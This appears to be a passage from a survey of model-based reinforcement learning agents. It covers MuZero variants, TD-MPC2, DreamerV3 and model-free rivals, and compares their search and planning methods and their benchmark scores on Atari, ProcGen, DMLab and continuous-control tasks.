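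The second version also handles continuous actions and needs fewer simulations per decision, 16 on Atari instead of 50. Both improvements build on other work that adapted MuZero's search.

### Few simulations: Gumbel MuZero

A search with few simulations can make a policy worse, as happened in the coin game after one simulation. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give another example in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Acting on the policy alone earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions, then picks the better one, always earns 0.

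Gumbel MuZero instead draws the actions to try at random from the policy, without repeats. In the example, the two draws include the good action 49% of the time, compared with 36% if repeats were allowed. The search almost always chooses the good action when it tries it, so the average return rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

To make the draws, the search adds a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability, and takes the actions with the highest totals. After it has estimated their values q(a), it chooses the one with the highest

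g(a) + ln π(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any function that increases with q. Without the last term, the winner would be an ordinary draw from the policy, worth 0.2 on average. Adding the last term can only change the winner to an action with an equal or higher value. The choice is therefore at least as good as the policy on average, even with two simulations. The proof assumes that the search knows the true value of each action it tries, which a learned model can't guarantee.

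With more simulations, the agent has to decide how to divide them among actions. MuZero's selection rule comes from problems where every trial counts towards the total reward. In a search, only the final choice matters, and a bad simulated move only wastes time. Gumbel MuZero therefore uses Sequential Halving at the root. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, it runs four rounds of 50 and drops the worse half of the actions after each round. Each action gets about three simulations in the first round, then the remaining eight get about six each, the next four about 12 and the last two 25.

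The schedule fixes visit counts in advance, so they are no longer a good measure of an action's quality. The new policy target uses the action values instead, raising the probability of actions that did well in the search and lowering that of actions that did badly. Actions the search never tried are assigned the policy's estimated average value, so their probabilities change only as needed to keep the total at one.

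Danihelka and colleagues tested the method on Go, chess and Atari. It matched MuZero with many simulations and did much better with few. On a 9 by 9 Go board, they trained agents with as few as two simulations per move, though they ran each setting only twice.

### Continuous actions: Sampled MuZero

EfficientZero handled its three control tasks by allowing five values for each dimension of an action. This doesn't scale to actions with many dimensions. The simulated dog in the DeepMind Control Suite has 38, which would give 5³⁸, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible actions.

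In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues avoid listing every action by searching over a small random sample. In their agent, Sampled MuZero, the policy network gives a probability distribution over all possible actions, and the search draws some of them and considers only those. As Danihelka and colleagues describe it, each sampled action gets the same prior. Actions the policy favours are already more likely to be sampled, so weighting them by probability again would count the same preference twice. Training then moves the policy towards the sampled actions that did well in the search. Hubert and colleagues tested this on Go and two suites of continuous control tasks.

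The search can only choose among the actions it samples, and a policy that has settled too early on poor actions may never sample a good one. EfficientZero V2 therefore draws some of its 16 candidates from the current policy, a bell curve over each action dimension, and the rest from a wider version of that curve. If the values are accurate, the extra candidates can't make the choice worse on average, because the best of several draws from the policy is on average at least as good as a single draw. Deeper in the tree, the agent samples only from the current policy and draws fewer actions, so it can look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

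EfficientZero V2 combines this sampling with Sequential Halving. On hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, its search did better with 8 simulations than Sampled MuZero's did with 50. Wang and colleagues evaluated the whole agent on 66 tasks: the 26 Atari games, 20 control tasks with input from body sensors, and 20 with images. The control results come from three runs per task.

### Planning without a tree: TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

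Tree search suits Go, where one wrong move can lose the game. In robot control, a small change in torque usually changes the movement only slightly, so an agent can start with a rough plan and adjust it. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, which builds on this idea, and *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made the method more robust.

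Both agents have an encoder, a deterministic dynamics network, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy network called the *policy prior*. The model trains on reward, value and a consistency loss like EfficientZero's, and has no decoder. To choose one action, TD-MPC2 does the following:

1. It encodes the observation as a latent state.
2. It sets up a bell curve for every action in a short plan. The means come from the plan it made at the previous step, shifted forward by one.
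3. It samples many action sequences from these curves and adds some from the policy prior.
4. It runs each sequence through the model, adds up the discounted rewards, and adds the discounted value of the last state.
5. It averages the best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher returns. The result gives new means and a new spread for each curve.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then draws the first action from the final curve and executes it. At the next observation, it plans again.

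An invented example with four sequences shows one round. The plan is two actions long, each action is a single number between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9.

| Sequence | Actions | Predicted rewards | Value of last state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 3 | 3.33 |
| B, from the policy prior | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 3 | 2.43 |
| C | −0.5, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1.62 |
| D | −0.9, −0.7 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

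The return of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33. Suppose the planner keeps the best two sequences. It weights each in proportion to e raised to the power of its return times a sharpness constant, here 1. A gets 71% of the weight and B gets 29%. The new mean for the first action is 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 0.68, and the mean for the second is about 0.32. The spread of each curve shrinks to 0.18, so the next round samples actions close to these means. If this were the last round, the agent would execute an action near 0.68, and 0.32 would become the starting mean for its next decision.

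The value of the last state makes a short plan workable. Without it, the planner would not account for anything after the second action, and B would look no better than D. Hansen and colleagues' 2022 agent also starts training with a one-step plan and lengthens it gradually, because early in training the model's errors would dominate a longer plan.

However, a bell curve can't represent two separate good plans. If a robot could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the average of the two plans would hit the obstacle. The planner then depends on later rounds to settle on one side.

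Unlike MuZero, which trains its policy network to copy the search, TD-MPC2 trains its policy prior to choose actions that the value function rates highly. It also uses the prior, not the planner, to choose the next action when computing value targets. Planning therefore affects learning only through the data the agent collects. This saves computation because the agent doesn't have to rerun the planner on old data. But the value at the end of each plan is then an estimate of the return from following the prior, not the planner, which usually performs better.

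Most of the changes in TD-MPC2 are meant to make training more stable. It predicts rewards and values as probabilities over bins on a logarithmic scale, much as DreamerV3 does. It divides the latent state into groups of numbers and forces the numbers in each group to be positive and sum to 1, which prevents the latent state from growing without limit. It also trains five value functions and computes each target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random, because a policy trained to maximize value will otherwise find states whose values are overestimated.

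With these changes, Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for 104 tasks from four suites, including locomotion, object manipulation and a simulated hand with muscles. They ran each task three times. Only ten of the tasks used images. They also trained a single network of 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. The network received a learned vector identifying the task and ignored any action dimensions a robot didn't have.

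Wang and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 latent states per decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 and reaches similar scores on tasks with body-sensor input. TD-MPC2 can evaluate all sequences in a round at once, which reduces the difference in time, but they report that EfficientZero V2 was still faster.

### Chance: Stochastic MuZero

In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles on a 4 by 4 grid, and equal tiles merge. After every move, a new 2 or 4 tile appears in a random empty cell. With six empty cells, a move has 12 possible outcomes. MuZero's dynamics function returns one latent state, which has to represent all 12.

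A deterministic model can predict the average value correctly, but a search through it can't plan a different response to each chance outcome. Suppose a safe move is worth 0.7, and a risky move leads to one of two positions with equal probability. In one position, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The player sees the position before choosing a direction, so the risky move is worth 1. If the training data contain left and right equally often in each position, a deterministic model learns that each direction earns 0.5 on average. A search through this model would value the risky move at 0.5 and choose the safe one.

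If the recorded player always responded correctly, the model would make the opposite mistake. Left and right would always succeed in the data, so the model would predict a reward of 1 for either, regardless of the position.

Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, solve this by splitting each transition in two. The agent's action leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the move but before the chance event. In 2048, this is the board after the tiles have moved and before the new one appears. The model then predicts a probability for each of a small number of *chance codes*. From the afterstate and a code, it predicts the reward and the next latent state.

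The codes have no preset meaning. During training, an encoder assigns a code to the real next observation, and the model learns to predict that code from the afterstate alone, much as DreamerV3's dynamics predictor uses only the recurrent memory. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already used discrete codes for the different effects an action might have, with a tree search over both actions and codes.

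In Stochastic MuZero, the search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search selects an action as before, and chance nodes. Each time a simulation passes through a chance node, it draws a code from the predicted probabilities, according to the AI news site Synced (2022). In the example, about half the simulations that try the risky move reach each of the two positions. The search finds that it should go left in one and right in the other, so its estimate for the risky move approaches 1.

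Stochastic MuZero's simulations have to cover different outcomes as well as different actions, so each branch gets fewer of them. Even so, it played as well as MuZero in Go, which has no chance events, and matched or exceeded the best previous results in 2048 and backgammon. All three games have clear rules and few kinds of random event, so these results don't show how well a small set of codes would describe something like a crowded street.

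### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent agents change what the search treats as a single step, how it builds the tree and how it represents a state. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the search take several actions in one step. Its network predicts an *option*, the longest sequence of likely actions whose combined probability stays above 50%. If every action has a probability of 80%, the option has three actions, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The dynamics network then predicts the state at the end of the option in one call, and the search decides whether to take the whole option or only its first action.

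With options of up to three actions, the average depth of OptionZero's search tree rose from 14.5 to 20.7. On 26 Atari games, the mean score rose from 923% to 1,054% of the human reference, a relative gain of about 14%. The agent did better in 20 games and worse in 6. Options of up to six actions helped in only 17 games. In Bank Heist, the score fell as options got longer, probably because the dynamics network had too many combinations to learn. About three-quarters of the options repeated one action, so much of the benefit may come from choosing how long to hold a button. Outside Atari, Huang and colleagues tested OptionZero only on a small grid maze.

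*TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) speeds up MuZero by removing the need to run simulations one after another. It uses a transformer to predict all the states in a section of the tree at once, with a mask that lets each state depend only on the actions leading to it. It replaces visit counts, which change after every simulation, with an estimate of how uncertain each value is.

TransZero trained about 11 times faster than MuZero on LunarLander, a simple landing game, and 2.5 times faster on a small grid world, with about the same final rewards. On LunarLander it needed only two simulations per move, each adding 84 states, while MuZero ran 50 simulations. Both environments have few actions. With the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, three layers of the tree would contain 6,174 states. Malmsten and Böhmer's measurements suggest that the speed advantage on one graphics card peaks at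 around 1,640 states and falls to half its peak at about 6,170. These results don't show how much time the method would save on Atari or Go.

In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) keep the search of EfficientZero V2 but give its model a separate vector for each object in the image. A network predicts how each object will change, based on its state, the action and its interactions with the other objects. They tested the agent, ObjectZero, on two simulated robot tasks, touching a target among other objects and lifting a block, with three runs each. It did about as well as EfficientZero V2 on both, even though its object detector had first trained on additional images from the same environment. Computation grows with the square of the number of objects, so planning would be slowest in crowded scenes, where representing objects separately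 might help most.

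## How do these agents perform across domains when data are plentiful?

The usual Atari budget of 200 million frames per game is about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames per second. MuZero's largest runs used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play. At these budgets, scores mostly reflect how well an agent eventually plays rather than how quickly it learns.

### MuZero's results in 2019

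MuZero played Go, chess and shogi against AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. Both agents ran 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured playing strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though MuZero's network had 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) and AlphaZero's had 20.

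An agent can learn the rules of a board game well enough to plan with them at a superhuman level. MuZero played a great many games to reach that level, and its replay buffer alone held a million.

On Atari, all the other agents in this table were model-free:

| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
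| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| UNREAL, tuned for each game | 250 million | 250% | 880% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| IMPALA | 200 million | 192% | 958% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of the 57 games, although R2D2 learned from almost twice as many frames. MuZero's lead in median score was small. At 200 million frames, MuZero with Reanalyse had a much clearer lead over LASER, with a median score of 731% compared with 431%.

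Even after 20 billion frames, MuZero scored below the human reference in six games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, almost zero in Venture, and 22% of the human reference in Private Eye, and it did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. DeepMind (2020) compared agents by the 5th percentile of their scores, which depends only on the worst few games. MuZero and R2D2 were far below the human reference on this measure, while Agent57, a new model-free agent, was above it.

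### DreamerV3 on four benchmarks

Hafner and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters throughout, apart from the replay ratio and model size, and compared DreamerV3 with a different specialist on each benchmark. The scores below come from their preprint:

| Benchmark | DreamerV3 | Main rival | Runs per task | GPU days per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200M frames | 830% median, 3,381% mean | MuZero: 693% median, 3,054% mean | 5 | 7.7 |
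| ProcGen, 50M frames | 66.0 | PPG: 64.9 | 1 (5 in the 2025 version) | 16.1 |
| DMLab, 100M frames | 71.4% | IMPALA: 66.3%, with 1 billion frames | 5 | 2.9 |
| BSuite | 66% | Boot DQN: 60% | 10 | 0.5 |

The ProcGen and BSuite figures are averages of normalised scores. The DMLab figure is the mean of human-normalised task scores, each capped at 100%.

Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO with a single configuration, which they had tuned to work well across domains. It reached a median of 180% on Atari, 42.8 on ProcGen, 35.9% on DMLab and 49% on BSuite, well behind DreamerV3 on all four. This is the best evidence that DreamerV3 is unusually general, because both agents kept their settings fixed and this PPO matched PPO's published score on ProcGen. But the agents trained on equal numbers of frames without using equal computation. In their 2025 version, Hafner and colleagues note that PPO runs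 about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a replay ratio of 32, which DreamerV3 used on Atari and DMLab.

On ProcGen, DreamerV3 finished only about one point ahead of PPG, a model-free extension of PPO. DreamerV3 won nine of the 16 games, some by a wide margin. It scored 23.8 in Plunder against PPG's 13.4, but only 8.6 in Bigfish against 31.3, and 11.0 in Fruitbot against 24.3. Plain PPO also beat it in those last two games.

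The preprint said that DreamerV3 "matches" PPG, but the 2025 version, with five runs per game instead of one, says that it "outperforms" PPG. More runs reduce the role of chance, but each agent leads by a wide margin on some games, so the overall winner still depends on which games the benchmark includes. Both agents also trained on unlimited levels, so the scores don't show how well either would generalise from a small set.

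On DMLab, DreamerV3 scored 71.4% after 100 million frames, beating IMPALA trained on ten times as much data. IMPALA scored 31.0% after 100 million frames and 85.1% after 10 billion. It was designed to spread learning over many machines, and Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that it was not meant to be data-efficient. Nobody knows whether DreamerV3 would catch up with 10 billion frames, because Hafner and colleagues considered a run of that length infeasible.

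DreamerV3's lead over IMPALA trained for a billion frames is also uneven, with higher scores on 16 of 30 tasks and lower scores on 12. Two of those 16 are visual tests on which IMPALA scored 0 even after a billion frames. PPO scored 30.0 and 76.6 on them after only 100 million frames, so IMPALA was a weak baseline there.

In BSuite's small diagnostic environments, DreamerV3 was weak at exploration, scoring 0.01 to Boot DQN's 0.68. In Deep Sea, where an agent reaches the treasure only by making the same slightly penalized move at every step, DreamerV3 scored 0 and Boot DQN scored 1. DreamerV3 scored higher than Boot DQN on memory (0.62 to 0.02) and on robustness to reward scale (0.82 to 0.60).

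Boot DQN trains several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it can explore in one direction throughout. DreamerV3's entropy bonus only makes individual actions more random, which almost never produces a long, exact sequence of actions.

### DreamerV3 and MuZero game by game

DreamerV3 has the higher score in more than half of the 57 Atari games at 200 million frames, and MuZero in more than a third. Many of the gaps are very large, as these human-normalised versions of Hafner and colleagues' raw scores show:

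| Game | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 7,710% | 1,920% |
| Beam Rider | 1,210% | 222% |
| Alien | 820% | 156% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 768% | 358% |
| Chopper Command | 124% | 12,190% |
| Krull | 925% | 6,390% |
| Berzerk | 63% | 416% |
| Freeway | 0% | 113% |
| Private Eye | 0.1% | 38% |

DreamerV3 leads on the mean by 327 percentage points, but about 212 of those come from one game, Chopper Command. Without that game, the lead shrinks to about 117 points.

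PPO, like MuZero, learns without reconstructing images, yet it scored 33 points in Freeway, almost the same as DreamerV3's 34. Reconstruction therefore can't be necessary for this game, even though Freeway seems to fit MuZero's dependence on finding its first rewards early, since the player earns a point only after crossing a busy road and random play scores about zero.

MuZero can also learn Freeway with more data. In the 2019 runs with 20 billion frames, it scored 33 points in Freeway. Its Chopper Command score was about 991,000, compared with 8,945 at 200 million frames. Its failures with less data therefore don't show that its model is unable to represent these games.

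MuZero outscores DreamerV3 in Beam Rider and Ms. Pac-Man, but the scores alone can't establish whether search is the reason. The two agents differ in many other ways, and MuZero's policy network also plays Atari well without search. Identifying which difference matters in any one game would require changing one component at a time.

### How far does the claim of generality hold?

Apart from PPO's, most of the scores compared with DreamerV3's on these benchmarks come from other papers. In one way this strengthens the result, since other researchers had often tuned those agents for the specific benchmark. But the published scores may come from different test settings or an outdated version of the agent.

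Test settings matter on Atari because the simulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues guarded against this by beginning each test game with up to 30 idle actions. Hafner and colleagues used *sticky actions*, where the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action throughout the game instead of taking the one the agent chose.

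The comparison also depends on the version of MuZero. Hafner and colleagues list a median of 693% for MuZero, close to the 731% from 2019. The 2021 version with Reanalyse had a median of 1,006% and a mean of 2,856% after the same 200 million frames. DreamerV3 has a higher mean but a lower median than that version. Differences in test settings could account for part of either gap, so DreamerV3's overall lead over MuZero on Atari is uncertain.

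Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Minecraft, but not on board games, where MuZero is strongest. DreamerV3 chooses actions without looking ahead, and these tests provide no evidence that it could match MuZero at Go or chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on board games and Atari but not on 3D worlds or continuous control, so DreamerV3 has the broader record.

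### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Newer agents have challenged DreamerV3 at the 200-million-frame budget, and the main ones don't use imagined rollouts. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) adds memory to Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), a model-free agent descended from Rainbow. Recurrent agents normally have to re-encode a long sequence of images at every update. The paper's method, RISE, encodes each image once with a fixed, pretrained network and stores the result, so the memory can cover 160 past observations with little extra computation.

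RISE raised BTR's interquartile mean on Atari by 35.6%. The combined agent trains on 200 million frames in under a day on a desktop computer, while DreamerV3 needs 7.7 days on a data-centre GPU. Clark and colleagues call its performance close to the state of the art, based on three runs per game. On ProcGen, RISE helped in some games but barely changed the overall score.

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) automated the design of the learning rule. A summary of their work, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that the resulting agent, Disco57, reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, or 1,386% of the human reference. Earlier rules designed by people scored lower. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it.

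The rule trains the agent to make predictions, but no person chose what the agent should predict. Oh and colleagues found that some of the predictions reflect upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's policy will soon be. Like MR.Q, this agent learns to predict but doesn't generate imagined experience.

With less data, DreamerV3 still compares well with small model-free agents. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports Atari scores after 10 million frames for DreamerV3 and ULD, a new agent that learns latent dynamics but does not learn behaviour from imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 scored 4,838 to ULD's 2,834 in Alien and 5,635 to 2,299 in Beam Rider, while ULD was ahead in Amidar, 595 to 470. However, DreamerV3's network is much larger than those of some rivals, with 187 million parameters on Atari compared with 4.4 million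 for MR.Q, according to Fujimoto and colleagues.

### Wayfarer and the hardest Atari games

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) tested a model-free agent called Wayfarer on ten games where progress has been slow. Wayfarer learns *options*, here meaning skills with their own policies that it can follow for several steps.

To find useful skills, one network learns features that change as slowly as possible during play. In Montezuma's Revenge, such a feature might have different values in two rooms connected by a single door, so a skill that changes the feature's value would take the agent through the door. Wayfarer uses five of these features and trains two options for each, one to raise its value and one to lower it.

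Some slow changes, such as the movement of the cars in Freeway, have nothing to do with the agent. The same network therefore also has to infer the agent's action from two observations. This favours features that the agent can influence. A separate network chooses among the game's 18 ordinary actions and the ten options, which last five steps on average. The agent also learns from the ordinary actions taken during an option, so it can later reach the same place without using the option.

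Lintunen and Machado ran Wayfarer five times per game for 200 million frames and compared it with the published DreamerV3 runs. The largest differences in average score were in these games:

| Game | Human reference | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,619 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
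| Solaris | 12,327 | 5,829 | 1,935 |

Averaged over all ten games, DreamerV3 scores about 58% of the human reference and Wayfarer 54%. Without Beam Rider, Wayfarer leads 57% to 41%. Lintunen and Machado conclude that Wayfarer matches DreamerV3 on this set, which seems fair. An agent without a world model can evidently explore these games as well as DreamerV3 does.

The options clearly contributed, since after 100 million frames the full agent's interquartile mean was 1.44 times that of a version without them. The comparison with DreamerV3 in individual games is less certain because DreamerV3's scores vary so much between runs. In Private Eye, its median run scored 39,990, far above its average of 26,287 and close to Wayfarer's median of 40,468.

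Wayfarer learned from one copy of each game, while DreamerV3 played 16 copies in parallel. DreamerV3 used the same learning settings for Atari as for its other domains. Lintunen and Machado report no results for Wayfarer on the other 47 Atari games or outside Atari.

Both agents still did worse than random play in Skiing, and neither scored above zero in Pitfall. Wayfarer had learned some of the skills Pitfall requires, though. A fifth of the way through training, one option could cross a deadly puddle, and another could jump over holes and climb back out after a fall.

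## How much do they gain when data are scarce?

Atari 100k gives an agent about two hours of play per game, a five-hundredth of the usual Atari budget. BBF, a model-free agent from 2023, outscores most of the agents that learn in imagination, although a world model should be especially useful with so little data. It is also hard to tell how much imagined experience itself helps, because the agents that use it often have bigger networks, more updates and better features as well.

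### Atari 100k from 2019 to 2026

SimPLe (2019) trains its policy on video frames that its model predicts. IRIS (2022) uses a transformer that predicts each image as a short sequence of discrete tokens. DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND also train their policies on their models' predictions, while EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2 search with their models before each move.

The scores below are human-normalised, so a score of 1 matches the reference human. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for IRIS, STORM, DIAMOND and BBF, and the lower scores for DreamerV3. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for MR.Q and the higher ones for DreamerV3. SimPLe's scores come from Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret's paper on IRIS, and EfficientZero's come from Ye and colleagues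 and Wang and colleagues.

| Agent | Year | Use of a learned model | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Imagined data | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search | 1.94 | 1.09 | not given |
| IRIS | 2022 | Imagined data | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Imagined data | 1.12 or 1.25 | 0.47 or 0.49 | 0.49 or 0.54 |
| STORM | 2023 | Imagined data | 1.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
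| BBF | 2023 | Features only | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Imagined data | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Search | 2.43 | 1.29 | not given |
| MR.Q | 2025 | Features only | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | Features only | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | None | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | Features only | not given | not given | 0.96 |

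EfficientZero V2 has the highest mean and median in the table. Chen and colleagues say their agent has the best median and interquartile mean of the methods they compare, but they leave out both versions of EfficientZero.

The imagination agents have high means because they do extremely well in a few games. DreamerV3 beats the reference human in 9 of the 26 games and DIAMOND does so in 11, and their interquartile means are about half to two-thirds of the human level. DIAMOND's mean is 0.19 higher than STORM's, but its median is 0.21 lower and their interquartile means are almost the same, so it is hard to say which agent is better.

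Some of the gaps in the table also depend on how researchers ran the test. DreamerV3's two means most likely come from two versions of its paper. The first preprint, from January 2023, gave 112%, and a later revision gave 125%. STORM is clearly ahead of the first figure and practically ties with the second.

EfficientZero played under somewhat easier conditions than DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues point out that it could start a new game before the old one had ended. These early resets can help an agent avoid using its limited steps on positions from which it learns little. EfficientZero also changed some of its settings on a schedule during training, while DreamerV3 kept them fixed.

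### BBF and its successors

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") belongs to the same family as DQN and Rainbow, but its network is much wider and deeper. In an earlier agent of this family, a larger network would have overfitted the small amount of data. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists the techniques that prevent overfitting in BBF. The agent periodically resets its convolutional layers, shrinks its weights slightly at each update, and changes the number of real rewards in its value targets during training. It also performs up to eight updates per environment step, compared with one update per four steps in DQN.

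Like MR.Q, BBF is model-free but still learns to predict, because one of its losses is a form of self-prediction called SPR. Comparing BBF with DreamerV3 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of modeling the environment.

Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF into an ensemble, MeanQ-BBF. It averages the copies' value estimates to choose actions and compute targets, which cancels some of the noise. Each copy has its own replay buffer, so their errors stay more independent.

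| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Feigenbaum and colleagues found that extra parameters helped only when they were divided among separate learners. The wider network did worse than ordinary BBF, probably because it overfitted. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, with five runs per game, so its lead is modest.

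All three agents made two updates per environment step, because the researchers lacked the computation for BBF's best setting of eight. BBF's published score at eight updates is about 1.05, higher than MeanQ-BBF's score at two. Quadrupling the updates therefore looks like a better use of computation than training five copies, although the two BBF scores come from different experiments. Nobody has yet run the ensemble with eight updates per step.

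Chen and colleagues instead investigated why value learning becomes unstable when an agent reuses its data heavily. One cause is a feedback loop that starts with a reward. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99. Training raises the estimated value of that action in the current state. The next state is usually similar, so the network's estimate for the same action rises there too. The Bellman update uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is now likely to be the one for this action, so the target rises again. In the worst case, the estimate approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, as if the reward came at every step forever.

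Their agent limits this effect in the targets for rewarded moves. It also averages over an ensemble and resets parameters when a few weights in a layer grow far larger than the rest. In tests on four games, the limit on rewarded moves clearly helped only in Alien. The agent leads BBF by 0.025 in interquartile mean, but Atari 100k results vary too much between runs for a gap that small to show which is better.

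### Agents that learn a model only for its features

MR.Q directly tests whether an agent can get the benefits of a model without using it to plan or generate data. Its encoder turns each observation into a vector of 512 numbers, then combines it with an action to get a second vector. A single linear layer uses this second vector to make all the predictions that train the encoder. During training, the agent feeds the predicted features back in for five steps, much as MuZero does. Training the value function and the policy on these features doesn't change the features.

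Fujimoto and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why this might work. Suppose the features are fixed and the value function is linear in them. An agent could fit a linear model of rewards and next features, then sum the model's predicted rewards over an infinite rollout. Or it could skip the model and apply ordinary value updates to the same data. Both methods give the same values, so in this case the model helps only if it leads to better features. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks like the ones in MR.Q and DreamerV3, and it applies only to evaluating one policy, not to searching for a better one.

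When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the prediction losses and trained the encoder through the value function alone, performance fell on every benchmark. It fell by 0.78 of the human reference on Atari. On the DeepMind Control Suite, it fell by 190 points out of 1,000 with body-sensor input but only 70 with image input.

NASDAQ predicts the next observation instead of its features. Earlier agents of this kind did badly on difficult robots, and Liu and colleagues traced this to differences in scale between sensors. A sensor whose readings vary by hundreds produces much larger prediction errors than one whose readings vary by tenths, so the first dominates the encoder's training. In one earlier agent, the prediction loss was at most 0.16 on four fairly easy tasks, but 139 on a humanoid and 272 on a running dog. Ma and colleagues found a similar imbalance between the image and reward losses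 in DreamerV2.

NASDAQ therefore rescales every sensor reading using its recent average and spread. The calculation skips episodes with unusually low returns, which probably reflect failed exploration. For images, ordinary pixel scaling is enough, and NASDAQ also predicts the sum of the next few rewards.

In ablations on Atari 100k, NASDAQ's mean score was 0.38 with no prediction tasks, 0.86 when it predicted the next image, and 0.93 when it also predicted near-term rewards. The median rose only when reward prediction was added, from 0.16 to 0.34, so image prediction by itself mainly helped in games where the agent was already doing well.

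The published results for ULD, from *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, should not count as separate evidence from those for MR.Q, which has nearly the same design. ULD's Gym scores and almost all of its Atari scores, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those Fujimoto and colleagues published for MR.Q a year earlier. In Alien, for example, both agents average 2,834 points, with an interval of 2,241 to 3,388. Results in reinforcement learning vary too much between runs for two separately trained agents to agree this closely. The comparison at 10 million frames, where DreamerV3 has a mean of 3.74 and ULD 2.54, is therefore in effect a comparison between DreamerV3 and MR.Q.

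### The ranking changes with the domain

Fujimoto and colleagues compared MR.Q with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and several specialists on four benchmarks. The Gym results cover five simulated walking and running robots, with a million steps each. They are scaled so that the model-free agent TD3 scores 1. The DeepMind Control results cover 28 tasks, with 500,000 steps each and a maximum score of 1,000. TD7 and DrQ-v2 are model-free agents that specialise in continuous control. All figures are means.

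| Agent | Gym | Control, body sensors | Control, images | Atari, 10M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 | 2.54 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 | 3.74 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 | not tested |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | not tested | not tested |
| DrQ-v2 | not tested | not tested | 510 | not tested |
| Rainbow | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.08 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 110 | −0.09 |

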